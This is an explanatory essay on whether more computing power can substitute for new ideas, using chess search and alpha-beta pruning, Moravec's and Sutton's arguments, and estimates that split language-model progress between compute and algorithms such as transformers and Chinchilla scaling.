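# Can More Computing Power Replace New Ideas in Forecasting and Hard Problem-Solving?

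## What would it mean for computing power to replace new ideas?

Computing power, or compute, is the number of arithmetic operations available for a task. It has grown exponentially since the 1950s, and people have used this growth in chess, weather forecasting, oil exploration, protein chemistry and artificial intelligence. Researchers disagree about how much progress it can produce by itself. Some think that hard problems can mostly be solved with enough computation, and that clever theories are a stopgap for people with slow machines. Others think that computation only speeds up existing methods, so the hardest problems require new ideas.

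The disagreement matters for anyone who wants to forecast AI, because spending on chips and data centres is fairly easy to project. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites forecasts that the computing power behind the largest training runs could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. If computing power drives progress, forecasting AI is largely a matter of forecasting that growth, but if progress depends on new concepts, the growth may be a poor guide, because nobody can predict when someone will have a new idea. For social problems, the disagreement affects where to put the effort. A government that wants to know what a new tax will do, or which countries are sliding towards civil war, can pay for a much bigger simulation or for years of theory and measurement, and the right choice depends on which of the two it lacks.

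### The terms

The unit of computing power is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. The EU's AI Act defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" (European Commission, *Article 3*). FLOP is a quantity, while FLOPS, with a capital S, measures operations per second; *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares them to a stock and a flow. A machine running at one petaFLOPS (10^15 operations per second) for a day performs 86,400 petaFLOP, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations.

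Training compute is the computation used to build a model, such as the operations that fitted AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, to known structures. Inference compute is the computation used each time the finished model runs, such as the operations a chatbot performs to produce one answer. More of either can improve the result. "Scaling" means adding computing power, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) while keeping the method the same.

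Conceptual progress is a new theory, representation, method or framing that changes what people can compute or what is worth computing. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, gives a clear example in the game of Nim, where two players take turns removing matches from piles. A player could search through every possible continuation, but a formula makes the search unnecessary. She writes the size of each pile in binary, one under the other, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play; otherwise, that player can force a win. With piles of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the middle column holds a single one, so she takes two matches from the pile of three, which leaves her opponent with an even count in every column.

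Algorithmic progress is the measured fall in the computing power needed to reach a given result, and it includes small refinements as well as new concepts. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, which found changes that cut the training time of a language model by 1%. Those changes were algorithmic progress, though they were hardly a new theory. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a laboratory that keeps the same chips and doubles the efficiency of its methods doubles its effective compute.

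Last, a checker is a procedure for determining, reliably and with little effort, whether a proposed answer is right. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can confirm a checkmate in seconds, which is part of why Shannon chose the game. A proposed pension reform has no checker, because the only way to find out whether it works is to adopt it and wait forty years.

### What the operations do

Programs use computing power to search through options, learn from data, or simulate a system, and many combine these. Chess is the standard example of search. Alan Turing wrote a chess algorithm before any machine could run it and worked through it by hand, taking 15 to 30 minutes per move to look two moves ahead. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites an estimate that a 2017 computer would need less than five milliseconds per move.

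Protein folding shows why learning differs from trying every possibility. A moderate-sized protein might have 10^300 possible configurations, too many to try, so AlphaFold adjusts its parameters until its predictions match structures that laboratories have already worked out. In simulations, such as weather models and oil companies' seismic models, the programmer divides the atmosphere or the rock into boxes, and the computer applies the equations of physics from box to box. Doubling the resolution in three dimensions takes eight times the computation.

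Search needs a way to score the options, learning needs relevant data, and simulation needs equations that are at least roughly correct. More computation may get better results from a weak scoring method or a limited dataset, but it doesn't by itself supply a scoring method, data or equations that are missing.

### Testing for replacement

We can test whether computing power can replace new ideas in a field by measuring how much results improve when we multiply the computing power but keep the ideas the same. We then compare that with the gain from better ideas on the same computing power.

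Hardly anyone runs this test on purpose, and the usual statistics are a poor substitute for it. Neil Thompson and his co-authors collected records of computer chess from 1957 to 2019 and found that differences in computing power account for 88% of the variation in playing strength. But the programs changed along with the machines, so the 88% includes the effect of whatever ideas made the new hardware usable, and the other 12% understates what ideas contributed. Thompson told MIT News' *Q&A* that people in weather forecasting also had to keep redesigning their algorithms to take advantage of 10 or 100 times more power, rather than just running an old program on a faster computer.

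Chess is one of the few fields with evidence from both halves of the test. Thompson and colleagues cite a study in which a modern chess program, on a single desktop machine of 1994, would have reached the level of world champion Garry Kasparov, several years before IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue got there with massively more computing power. They also cite work in which old programs become much stronger on modern hardware. Each input makes up for a good deal of the other. (The first result isn't perfectly clean, because today's programmers tune their programs on fast machines.)

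That pattern is partial replacement, in which extra computation provides some of what a missing idea would have provided. Full replacement would mean that the old method, with enough extra computation, could do everything the new idea does at an affordable price. The opposite case is complementarity, in which the scarcer input limits the result and adding more of the other hardly helps.

Economists put a number on this, the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula for the output from computing power K and research labour L; with "ideas" in place of labour, and equal weights, it reads

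F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

With one unit each of computing power and ideas, output is also one. If computing power then rises to 1,000 units while ideas stay fixed, the increase in output depends on σ. If σ is 2, output rises to about 266. At the dividing line of σ = 1, where the formula becomes √(KL), it rises to about 32. If σ is 0.5, it rises to just under 2, and no further increase in computing power will push it past 2. The whole dispute could therefore be restated as a dispute about σ, although nobody has a unit for ideas, and σ surely differs between problems.

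### A worked example from chess

*A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) puts the average number of moves open to a chess player at about 35. A program that looks one ply (one move by one player) ahead therefore has about 35 positions to score. At two plies it has about 35 × 35 = 1,225, and at four plies about 1.5 million. The count at a depth of D plies is about 35^D.

With 1,000 times more computing power and the same method, the program can search about two plies further, or one move for each side, since 35 to the power 1.94 is about 1,000. A millionfold increase adds not quite four plies. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves per position and a game of 40 moves for each side, which gave some 10^120 possible continuations from the opening position. He estimated that a machine checking one every microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. Exhaustive search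 could therefore fully replace chess knowledge in theory, but it would take far too long in practice.

The alternative is to change the method. Suppose White has found that move A leaves her a pawn ahead even after Black's best reply. She turns to move B, and the first reply she examines lets Black take her queen for nothing. She can reject B without examining the other replies, because none of them could make B better than A. Alpha-beta pruning applies this reasoning at every level of the tree. The program keeps track of alpha, the score that the player to move can already guarantee, and beta, the highest score that her opponent will allow. It abandons a branch as soon as the branch falls outside these bounds, and it still finds the same value as an exhaustive search to the same depth.

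How much work this saves depends on luck with the order of the moves. If the program always happens to try the best move first, it has to score only W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1 positions, where W is the number of moves per position and the brackets round D/2 up and down. Marsland credits the proof to Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore. For W = 35 the formula gives:

| Depth in plies | Exhaustive search | Alpha-beta at its best | Saving |
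|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 | 18-fold |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 | 613-fold |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 | 21,000-fold |
| 8 | 2.25 trillion | 3.0 million | 750,000-fold |

A computer that can examine about 1.5 million positions searches four plies deep by exhaustive search and, at best, seven with alpha-beta. An eighth ply would require twice as many positions. Alpha-beta is a single idea that nearly doubles the depth for the same work, whereas a thousandfold increase in computing power added two plies. Real programs fall short of alpha-beta's best case, but they get closer to it by using more chess knowledge, for example by trying captures first.

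The last column of the table shows that the saving from alpha-beta grows with search depth. On a machine that can search only two plies, alpha-beta is equivalent to an 18-fold increase in computing power; at eight plies, it is equivalent to a 750,000-fold increase. With alpha-beta, 1,000 times more computing power adds almost four plies, compared with two without it. Here, either input alone makes the program stronger, and each raises the value of the other.

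Without alpha-beta, Shannon concluded that a brute-force chess program would be both slow and weak, and preferred one that examined only a few plausible moves. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Type A Strategy* dates the success of brute force to the 1970s and attributes it to alpha-beta and its later refinements. Alpha-beta required no new hardware, yet Turing, Shannon and the other early chess programmers did not notice it, according to a remark by the AI pioneer John McCarthy reproduced on the wiki's *Alpha Beta* page. A history of computer chess that credits brute force alone therefore leaves out the ideas that made brute force practical.

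In the chess records that Thompson and colleagues gathered, a tenfold increase in computing power goes with a gain of 242 points in Elo, the chess rating scale. A player with that advantage can expect to score about 80% against the weaker one. The next 242 points take another tenfold increase. Ratings therefore rise linearly as computing power grows exponentially, which is worthwhile as long as that growth stays cheap.

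### When computation produces ideas

Once computers do some of the research, computing power and ideas are less separate than the discussion so far implies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI systems that discovered algorithms more efficient than long-standing human designs. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) lists what an AI laboratory does with its computing power (serving customers, making models more capable, making them safer) and notes that the business is unusual because the models can themselves do AI research. A laboratory can then use computing power to produce new ideas.

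Whitfill and Wu write research labour as H + AK/c, where H is the number of human researchers, K the inference compute, c the computing power that one AI researcher needs, and A the efficiency of the algorithms. The equation treats AI researchers as equal to human ones, and doubling the inference compute doubles their number. However, researchers also need computing power for experiments, and without it even a large number of them may achieve little. To see how much this matters, Whitfill and Wu used data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate σ, which measures how easily labour and computing power substitute for each other. One version of their model gives σ = 2.58, which makes the two good substitutes. The other version counts how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company can run, and gives σ of about zero, which means that more of one doesn't help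 without more of the other. The estimates rest on 27 data points and a good deal of guesswork, so they can't settle which version is right.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to the assumption in such models that having more researchers makes up for having less able ones. Taken literally, it implies that some number of freshman computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. With his calibrated σ of 0.61, if AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited computing power for running AI researchers raises research output to only about six times what humans manage alone. If AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks, the limit is roughly 370 times. The limit rises only if AI becomes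 able to do new kinds of work, which running more copies of the same AI doesn't achieve. In 49% of his simulation runs, AI progress undergoes a self-sustaining acceleration on a fixed stock of chips, though the simulations leave out possible shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

The two-way test still works despite this complication if we count an idea as an idea no matter who or what found it, count the operations used to find it as computing power, and keep the research system fixed. If the same system finds better concepts when given ten times the computing power, then computing power has replaced human ideas in that field. If people must first redesign the system, computing power has not replaced their ideas, though it may later.

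## Has computing power beaten human knowledge in AI?

In a May 1976 essay, Hans Moravec, a graduate student at Stanford, blamed the disappointing results of AI research on slow computers. In a 2019 essay, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding it for good outcomes), concluded from the history of AI that researchers who relied on computing power had repeatedly beaten those who relied on their own expertise. People who think computing power drives AI still draw on Moravec's forecast and Sutton's reading of history.

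### Moravec and raw power

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, began by estimating how far computers lagged behind brains. About a million nerve fibres run from the eye to the brain, so he treated vision as a million-pixel picture, refreshed ten times a second. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as detecting edges, and he took this to mean that the brain performs a thousand operations on every picture. That makes 10,000 whole-picture operations per second. The PDP-10, a typical computer in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one, so the brain was about 1.6 million times faster. He then cut this to 100,000, since a program needn't apply every operation to every part of the picture. A second estimate, based on the number of neurons and how often they can fire, also gave a factor of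 about a million.

Moravec thought this gap distorted the whole field. He believed that people already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems, and that they were wasting their effort looking for solutions that needed less computing power and might not exist. He compared them to engineers who try to design the perfect aeroplane from first principles when they need a stronger engine. With enough power, even a clumsy plane can fly, and its builders can then learn aerodynamics by flying it. Moravec still expected new ideas, but he thought many would come from experiments that slow machines made impossible.

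The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years. Moravec expected microprocessors to speed this up to a thousandfold in ten years, so that a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a human brain by about 1986. That was far too early. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected the necessary hardware in the 2020s, though he now meant cheap machines.

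*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) replied to the essay 17 days later. The reply is unsigned, but the file is under JMC, John McCarthy's initials. McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" and, according to Stanford News' *Stanford's John McCarthy, seminal figure of artificial intelligence, dies at 84* (2011), directed Stanford's AI laboratory from 1965 to 1980. The commenter granted that the shortest path to AI might well include a millionfold increase in processing power, but saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billionfold increase. The commenter also called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false".

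The commenter also proposed a test. If people knew how to solve vision by brute force, they could demonstrate it on a single picture. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and a newer machine could do it in nine hours.

This is a good way to tell whether a field lacks speed or lacks a method, but it fails for methods that have to learn. A program learning from a million pictures would have needed about 5,000 years to go through them once on the PDP-10. Researchers with slow machines couldn't have discovered that such a method works, so Moravec had a point about experiments, even if he was wrong about what people already knew.

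McCarthy's joke about the balance between genius and resources survives in several versions. In the Bend Bulletin's *McCarthy early theorist of AI coding, e-commerce* (2011), he asks for 1.8 Einsteins and a tenth of the Manhattan Project's funding. Guillén Torres's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* dates another version to 1978, with 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and the funding of 0.3 Manhattan Projects. Both versions ask for more genius than money, but neither places the Einsteins before the Manhattan Project in time. At a 1984 conference described in Johnson's *The State of the Art* (1984), McCarthy said more soberly that AI might lack only one Einstein, but that he thought it more likely to resemble genetics, which took about a century to get from Mendel's peas to the structure of DNA.

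Moravec later narrowed the disagreement in *Ripples and Puddles*, where he conceded that unsolved conceptual problems might plausibly be what holds back machine reasoning. But he found the idea "preposterous" for sight and hearing, because the raw data alone were enough to overwhelm computers.

### Sutton's four steps

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, starts from the falling price of computation. During a typical research project a team has roughly the same computing power throughout, so about the only way to improve a program is to add something the team knows about the problem. Over a slightly longer period, massively more computing power arrives. His argument runs as follows:

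1. AI researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps at first, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the knowledge even holds back further progress.
4. A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses search and learning to exploit much more computation.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Suppose one team teaches its chess program about pawn structure and gains 242 rating points, roughly the gain associated with a tenfold increase in computing power. If computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, a rival team that adds no knowledge will reach the first team's current rating in five years, but by then the first team will have faster computers too. It will stay ahead as long as its knowledge is still worth 242 points. The rival can overtake it only if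 that knowledge loses value, or does harm, as machines get faster.

Sutton gives some reasons why computing power might beat human knowledge. Time that researchers spend on adding knowledge is time they don't spend on using computation, and they become attached to their approach. Adding knowledge also complicates a program and makes it harder to scale. Chess also suggests that deep search can make knowledge redundant. A rule against leaving the queen undefended adds little to a program that already searches far enough ahead to find the capture.

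Some ideas, such as alpha-beta pruning, become more useful as computing power grows. One can read Sutton as distinguishing these from ideas that become less useful, although he describes the contrast as one between human knowledge and general methods.

### Chess, Go, speech and vision

Before 1997, most computer-chess researchers wanted programs to use a human understanding of the game. That year, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov with massive, deep search on special hardware. Sutton recalls that the researchers who had favored human understanding protested that people don't play chess that way. The attempt to imitate a master's thinking was abandoned. But Sutton also notes that learning played little part in Deep Blue, so its programmers still had to supply most of its method for scoring positions. Massive hardware wasn't the only way to reach that level either, since a modern program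 could have done it on a 1994 desktop.

Go followed about twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by using expert knowledge or special features of the game. DeepMind's AlphaGo instead combined search with a value function, a learned estimate of how likely a player is to win from a given position. The program played against itself and adjusted its estimates based on who won. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton described AlphaGo as largely a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, Gerry Tesauro's backgammon program, with an innovation in the search.

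AlphaGo began with records of human games. Its successor AlphaZero learned from self-play alone and became stronger. This comparison comes closest to a controlled experiment in Sutton's history, since the same company removed the human examples and kept the same game. But the architecture changed too, as Patel pointed out to Sutton, so removing the examples may not explain all of the improvement. People also still supplied the rules of Go, the tree search and the design of the network.

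Sutton's example from speech recognition is a competition that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states. Each state has some probability of producing a given sound and of leading to each possible next state. The program estimates these probabilities from recordings and then finds the chain that best explains a new one. The statistical approach won, and deep learning has since further reduced the role of human knowledge. Hidden Markov models replaced hand-written rules, but they were themselves based on a mathematical idea about the structure of speech, and they remained in use until neural networks displaced them.

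Early vision researchers had programs look for edges, "generalized cylinders", or SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small patches of an image. Sutton says the field has discarded all this and modern networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance. But convolution itself builds in a lot of knowledge about images. It applies the same small filter at every point, so a network that has learned to detect an ear in one corner can detect it anywhere. For a picture of 256 × 256 pixels, a layer that connects every input pixel to every output pixel has about 4.3 billion adjustable weights, whereas a 3 × 3 filter has nine. Applying the filter also takes about 7,000 times fewer multiplications.

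In *A Better Lesson*, a reply from the following week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks first objected that people had designed convolution, and that training a network to learn the same thing from examples would take many orders of magnitude more computation. A reader's comment below the post offers a plausible explanation for why convolution survived when the cylinders didn't: built-in knowledge should rule out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones. A theory that builds every object out of cylinders rules out many correct solutions, while convolution rules out very few, because an ear is an ear wherever it appears in a picture.

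### Objections and replies

Sutton's general methods were also new ideas. Running older methods on faster machines did not produce backpropagation or the transformer. Backpropagation calculates how much each parameter of a network contributes to an error, so a learning program can correct millions of parameters at once. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the computing power needed for a given result by an amount researchers have since tried to measure.

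Evidence that a larger model sometimes does worse than a smaller one doesn't refute Sutton. He writes that computation produced results when it became available and "a means was found to put it to good use", and he wants researchers to build in methods of discovery instead of their own discoveries. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel also reads him as saying that the aim is to find techniques that use computing power effectively and scalably, not to use as much of it as possible.

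This reply makes the essay easier to defend but harder to test. Sutton counts convolution among the few things a modern network needs, while Brooks counts it as human design. If people call a method general only after it has succeeded, general methods will always succeed. Anyone using the lesson as a guide has to say beforehand which parts of today's systems will prove unnecessary.

It also matters that the four cases had a clear score or plenty of data. The rules of chess and Go determine the winner, and a program can play itself as often as its owners can afford. For speech and vision, people could collect recordings and pictures in bulk. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) accepts that computation with general methods keeps winning, and asks which problems resemble search and learning closely enough for this to hold.

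Sutton answers that experience can supply both the data and the score. A program that predicts what will happen next can check its prediction against what does happen, without anyone labeling the data. Patel asked him about goals with distant rewards, such as founding a company that might pay off after ten years. Sutton replied that a value function can handle these goals by estimating eventual success. Progress raises the estimate, and the increase rewards the steps that produced it. That works if the program can learn a good value function. AlphaZero learned one from millions of finished games, but nobody can found a million companies, or try a pension reform a million times, to learn which early signs predict success.

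Brooks's main complaint is about cost. Only very large companies could afford to train many of the networks of 2019, and he thought this unsustainable. Some computer architects were reporting that the doubling time for computation on a chip was lengthening from one year towards twenty. A self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain runs on 20. So far, the supply of computation has held up better than he expected. The largest training runs have kept growing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites forecasts of much more growth by 2030. But part of this growth comes from bigger budgets, whereas Sutton's argument rests on computation getting cheaper. If companies stopped raising their budgets, further growth would depend on falling prices alone.

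Brooks also argued that the human work had shifted from writing rules for recognising objects to designing network architectures, choosing training procedures and labelling pictures. He cited a network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. A person wouldn't make that mistake, because stop signs are red and speed-limit signs are white. A larger training set could fix the network, but people would then be putting their knowledge into the labels.

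Defenders can reply that this kind of work scales better than writing rules, and that self-play removed the need for labels in Go. Outside games, though, Brooks's point has held up. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments to teach models particular skills, such as navigating a web browser or using Excel to build a financial model.

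None of these replies addresses a weakness in how Sutton selected his evidence. He chose his four cases because they were prominent, and he doesn't count the projects in which researchers added computing power and made no progress, or those in which built-in knowledge remained useful. His essay shows that the pattern has occurred several times in important fields, but it can't show how often it occurs.

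### Do language models follow the lesson?

Many people cite Sutton's essay as a reason to build ever larger language models. When Patel put this to him in September 2025, Sutton was noncommittal at first and called it an interesting question. Language models use massive computation, but they also absorb a great deal of human knowledge, because they learn from text that people wrote and perform better the more of it they get. To Sutton this looks like the second of his four steps. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would then be another example of an approach built on human knowledge losing to one that relies on computation.

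His underlying complaint is that a language model learns what a person would say, but gets no signal in ordinary conversation about whether its answer was right. He says it therefore has no real goal and doesn't change when events differ from its predictions. He makes a partial exception for mathematics, where a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But he says a system has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world from experience.

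Patel argues that learning from people and learning from experience go together. Developers had already trained language models with rewards for correct answers, and such models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He argues that this training could not have worked without the human text. A rough calculation supports him. A program that chose at random from 50,000 word fragments would produce one particular answer of 100 fragments about once in 10^470 attempts, so even if trillions of different answers were acceptable, it would almost certainly never earn its first reward. In Go, a game between two players who choose random moves still ends with a winner. This may be why AlphaZero could learn without human examples while language models, so far, can't.

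Sutton replied that in every earlier case people could have started with human knowledge and scaled up afterwards, but that this always turned out badly. He speculated that the reason was that people got locked into their first approach. AlphaGo counts against "always", since it started from human games and still surpassed every human player. Patel concedes that the models can't yet learn continually on the job and that they depend on a limited supply of human data. He thinks that whatever eventually succeeds them will probably follow Sutton's vision.

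*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is harsher. It accuses Sutton of "a form of essentialism", in which people declare that language models can never do something even as the models do it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is closer to Sutton because he expects new research to be needed. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and predicted another age of research from 2026. He now runs his own company, Safe Superintelligence, so he has a stake in being right. Sutton's prediction has not yet come true, since no system that learns purely from experience has overtaken language models at the work they do.

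Sutton treats the lesson as an empirical observation about 70 years of history, not a law. When Patel asked whether it would still hold once AI reached human level, he answered that it needn't apply to the next 70 years. For the first 70, his history supports the claim that when computation becomes cheap, the methods that win are those that keep improving as people add more of it. That is narrower than the claim that computing power beats ideas. Chess comes closest to a victory for an old method on faster machines. In Go, speech and vision, the knowledge-based researchers had faster machines too, and they lost to people with a different method. Researchers still had to invent the winning methods, and it's unclear from Sutton's four cases how much of the improvement came from the inventions and how much from the machines.

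## How much of AI's progress came from computing power, and how much from ideas?

Sutton's four cases can't show how much of AI's progress came from new methods and how much from faster machines, but researchers have tried to measure it, mostly for language models. In the decade or so to 2023, the computing power used for notable language models grew about ten-million-fold. In that time, by the best-known estimate, better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 22,000. These figures don't settle the question, because they depend on how researchers divide the credit and because some of the gain came from methods and computing power together.

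### Crediting the remainder to ideas

To explain why a country became richer, economists first estimate how much of the growth came from extra workers and machines. They attribute the rest, called the Solow residual, to technology. Since nobody observes technology directly, the residual also includes whatever else they failed to measure. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress in the same way.

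In AI, researchers start with a scaling law, a formula for how performance improves as computing power grows and the methods stay the same. Suppose a new model uses four times as much computing power as its predecessor but performs as well as the old methods would have with 12 times as much. Its effective compute has grown 12-fold. Computing power accounts for a factor of four, so researchers credit the remaining factor of three to algorithms.

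Anson Ho and colleagues did this for hundreds of models in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), the source of the 22,000 figure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) equates that figure with the necessary computing power halving about every eight months. Since the two inputs multiply, their shares only make sense on a logarithmic scale. Ten million is seven factors of ten and 22,000 is about 4.3, so computing power accounts for roughly 60% of the progress and algorithms for roughly 40%.

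This method can't easily separate the effects of the two inputs, because the models with the most computing power were usually also the newest and had the best algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for this could cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around the problem. They first combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, on which GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then assumed that

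capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k measures how much computing power helps and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, such as Meta's LLaMA 2, because the developers had trained these with the same methods and data. The average was 0.168, so ten times more computing power adds about 0.39 to the score. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better methods was therefore worth as much as multiplying computing power by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

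However, the estimates come from only three model families, with central values of about 4×, 5× and 20× a year. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1× to 50×. The highest estimate comes from LLaMA 3.1, the family in which extra computing power seemed to help least, so more of the improvement is attributed to algorithms.

The following table shows how much the answer depends on the choice of estimate. The last column assumes that training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the trend Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models. Two of the rates come from a list that Cunningham and colleagues compiled.

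| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Computing power's share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Main training phase, extrapolated to large models | 2.1-fold | 66% |
| Ho's 2024 study | Main training phase | 2.8-fold | 58% |
| Whitfill's 2025 estimate | All stages of development | 3.5-fold | 53% |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmark scores | 6-fold | 44% |
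| Ho's 2026 estimate | All stages of development | 10-fold | 38% |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The lower ones cover pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. The higher ones also include later work, such as training models to reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning alone was equivalent to a tenfold increase in the computing power used for pre-training, though reasoning models also use much more computing power for each answer.

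The estimate also depends on which models researchers compare. The sixfold estimate follows the most capable models at each date, so it is the better guide to how much the leaders gained from better methods. When Ho and colleagues instead followed the models that got the most out of their computing power, whatever their size, they found about ninefold a year. That estimate is more useful for judging how quickly a developer with modest resources can catch up with an older leading model.

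### Two ideas that did most of the work

Knowing how much progress computing power leaves unexplained doesn't show which ideas produced it. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out by building small language models and removing improvements one at a time, a technique known as ablation. Among other things, they changed how the model marks each word's position, how it keeps its internal numbers in a manageable range, and which procedure adjusts its parameters. After each change, they measured how much computing power the model needed to reach the same accuracy.

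Most of the changes helped very little, and none doubled efficiency. Their effects also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the older type of network, gave a predicted 21.7-fold improvement, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues then added generous estimates from other research for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word. This brought the total to about 76-fold, roughly 1/290 of the 22,000-fold figure.

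The researchers suspected that some ideas help more on bigger machines. To test this, they trained three model designs at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The first was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard design before 2017, which reads text in order and keeps a running memory of it. The second was a modern transformer, which can look back at all the earlier words directly. The third was a "retro" transformer, which lacked four of the refinements added since 2017.

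As computing power grew, the retro and modern transformers improved at almost the same rate, so the later refinements gave about the same benefit at every size. The LSTM improved more slowly. It needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach one level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

A little algebra shows why the gap keeps widening. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and part of that loss is irreducible because text isn't fully predictable. Suppose the rest falls as aC^(−p) for the LSTM and bC^(−q) for the transformer, where C is computing power and q is larger than p. If the transformer can match an LSTM trained with C operations by using only C/f, setting the two losses equal gives

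f = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1−p/q).

The transformer's advantage f therefore grows with computing power C. For example, if p were three-quarters of q, f would grow tenfold for every 10,000-fold increase in C.

The other scale-dependent idea concerns how to divide computing power between model size and training data. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, gives the usual rule of thumb that training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra computing power into larger models. In 2022, the study behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with a hundred times the computing power should use ten times as many parameters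 and ten times as much data. Following the earlier advice wasted little computing power on small models but more and more as models grew. Kaplan's team got the proportions wrong partly because the models they studied were too small.

Extrapolated to a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, the results were:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with transformers
- 3.7-fold from Chinchilla's way of dividing the budget
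- 2.6-fold from everything else that Gundlach and colleagues included

These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total and Chinchilla for another 16%, or 88% together. The total includes only the gains that could be reconstructed, and it is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain in Ho's 2024 study. If the larger figure is right, the two ideas still account for about 72% of it on the same scale.

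The extrapolation is long because the training runs that reached 10^22 FLOP used about a million times more computing power than the smallest runs in the fit. The two ideas keep their majority share even if the measured difference between the exponents is off by a quarter in either direction. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test improvements in training data, which some researchers think explain most of what gets called algorithmic progress, and they stopped at 2023, before reasoning models. Still, the evidence fits a few large changes much better than a steady stream of small ones.

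### Why the shares don't add up

All the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues considered increase efficiency only about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP, but 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The ideas are the same in both cases, so the additional factor of 168 requires both the ideas and about a million times more computing power. Growth accounting attributes this whole factor to algorithms, but one could just as well attribute it to the computing power that made the ideas more effective.

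Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula to illustrate how the gains from computing power and ideas can depend on each other. In it, capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If both start at 10, capability is 100. Raising only A to 100 changes nothing, because there isn't enough computing power to use the better algorithms. Raising only T to 100 increases capability tenfold, to 1,000, while raising both increases it a hundredfold, to 10,000. Any division of that hundredfold gain between computing power and ideas is therefore arbitrary.

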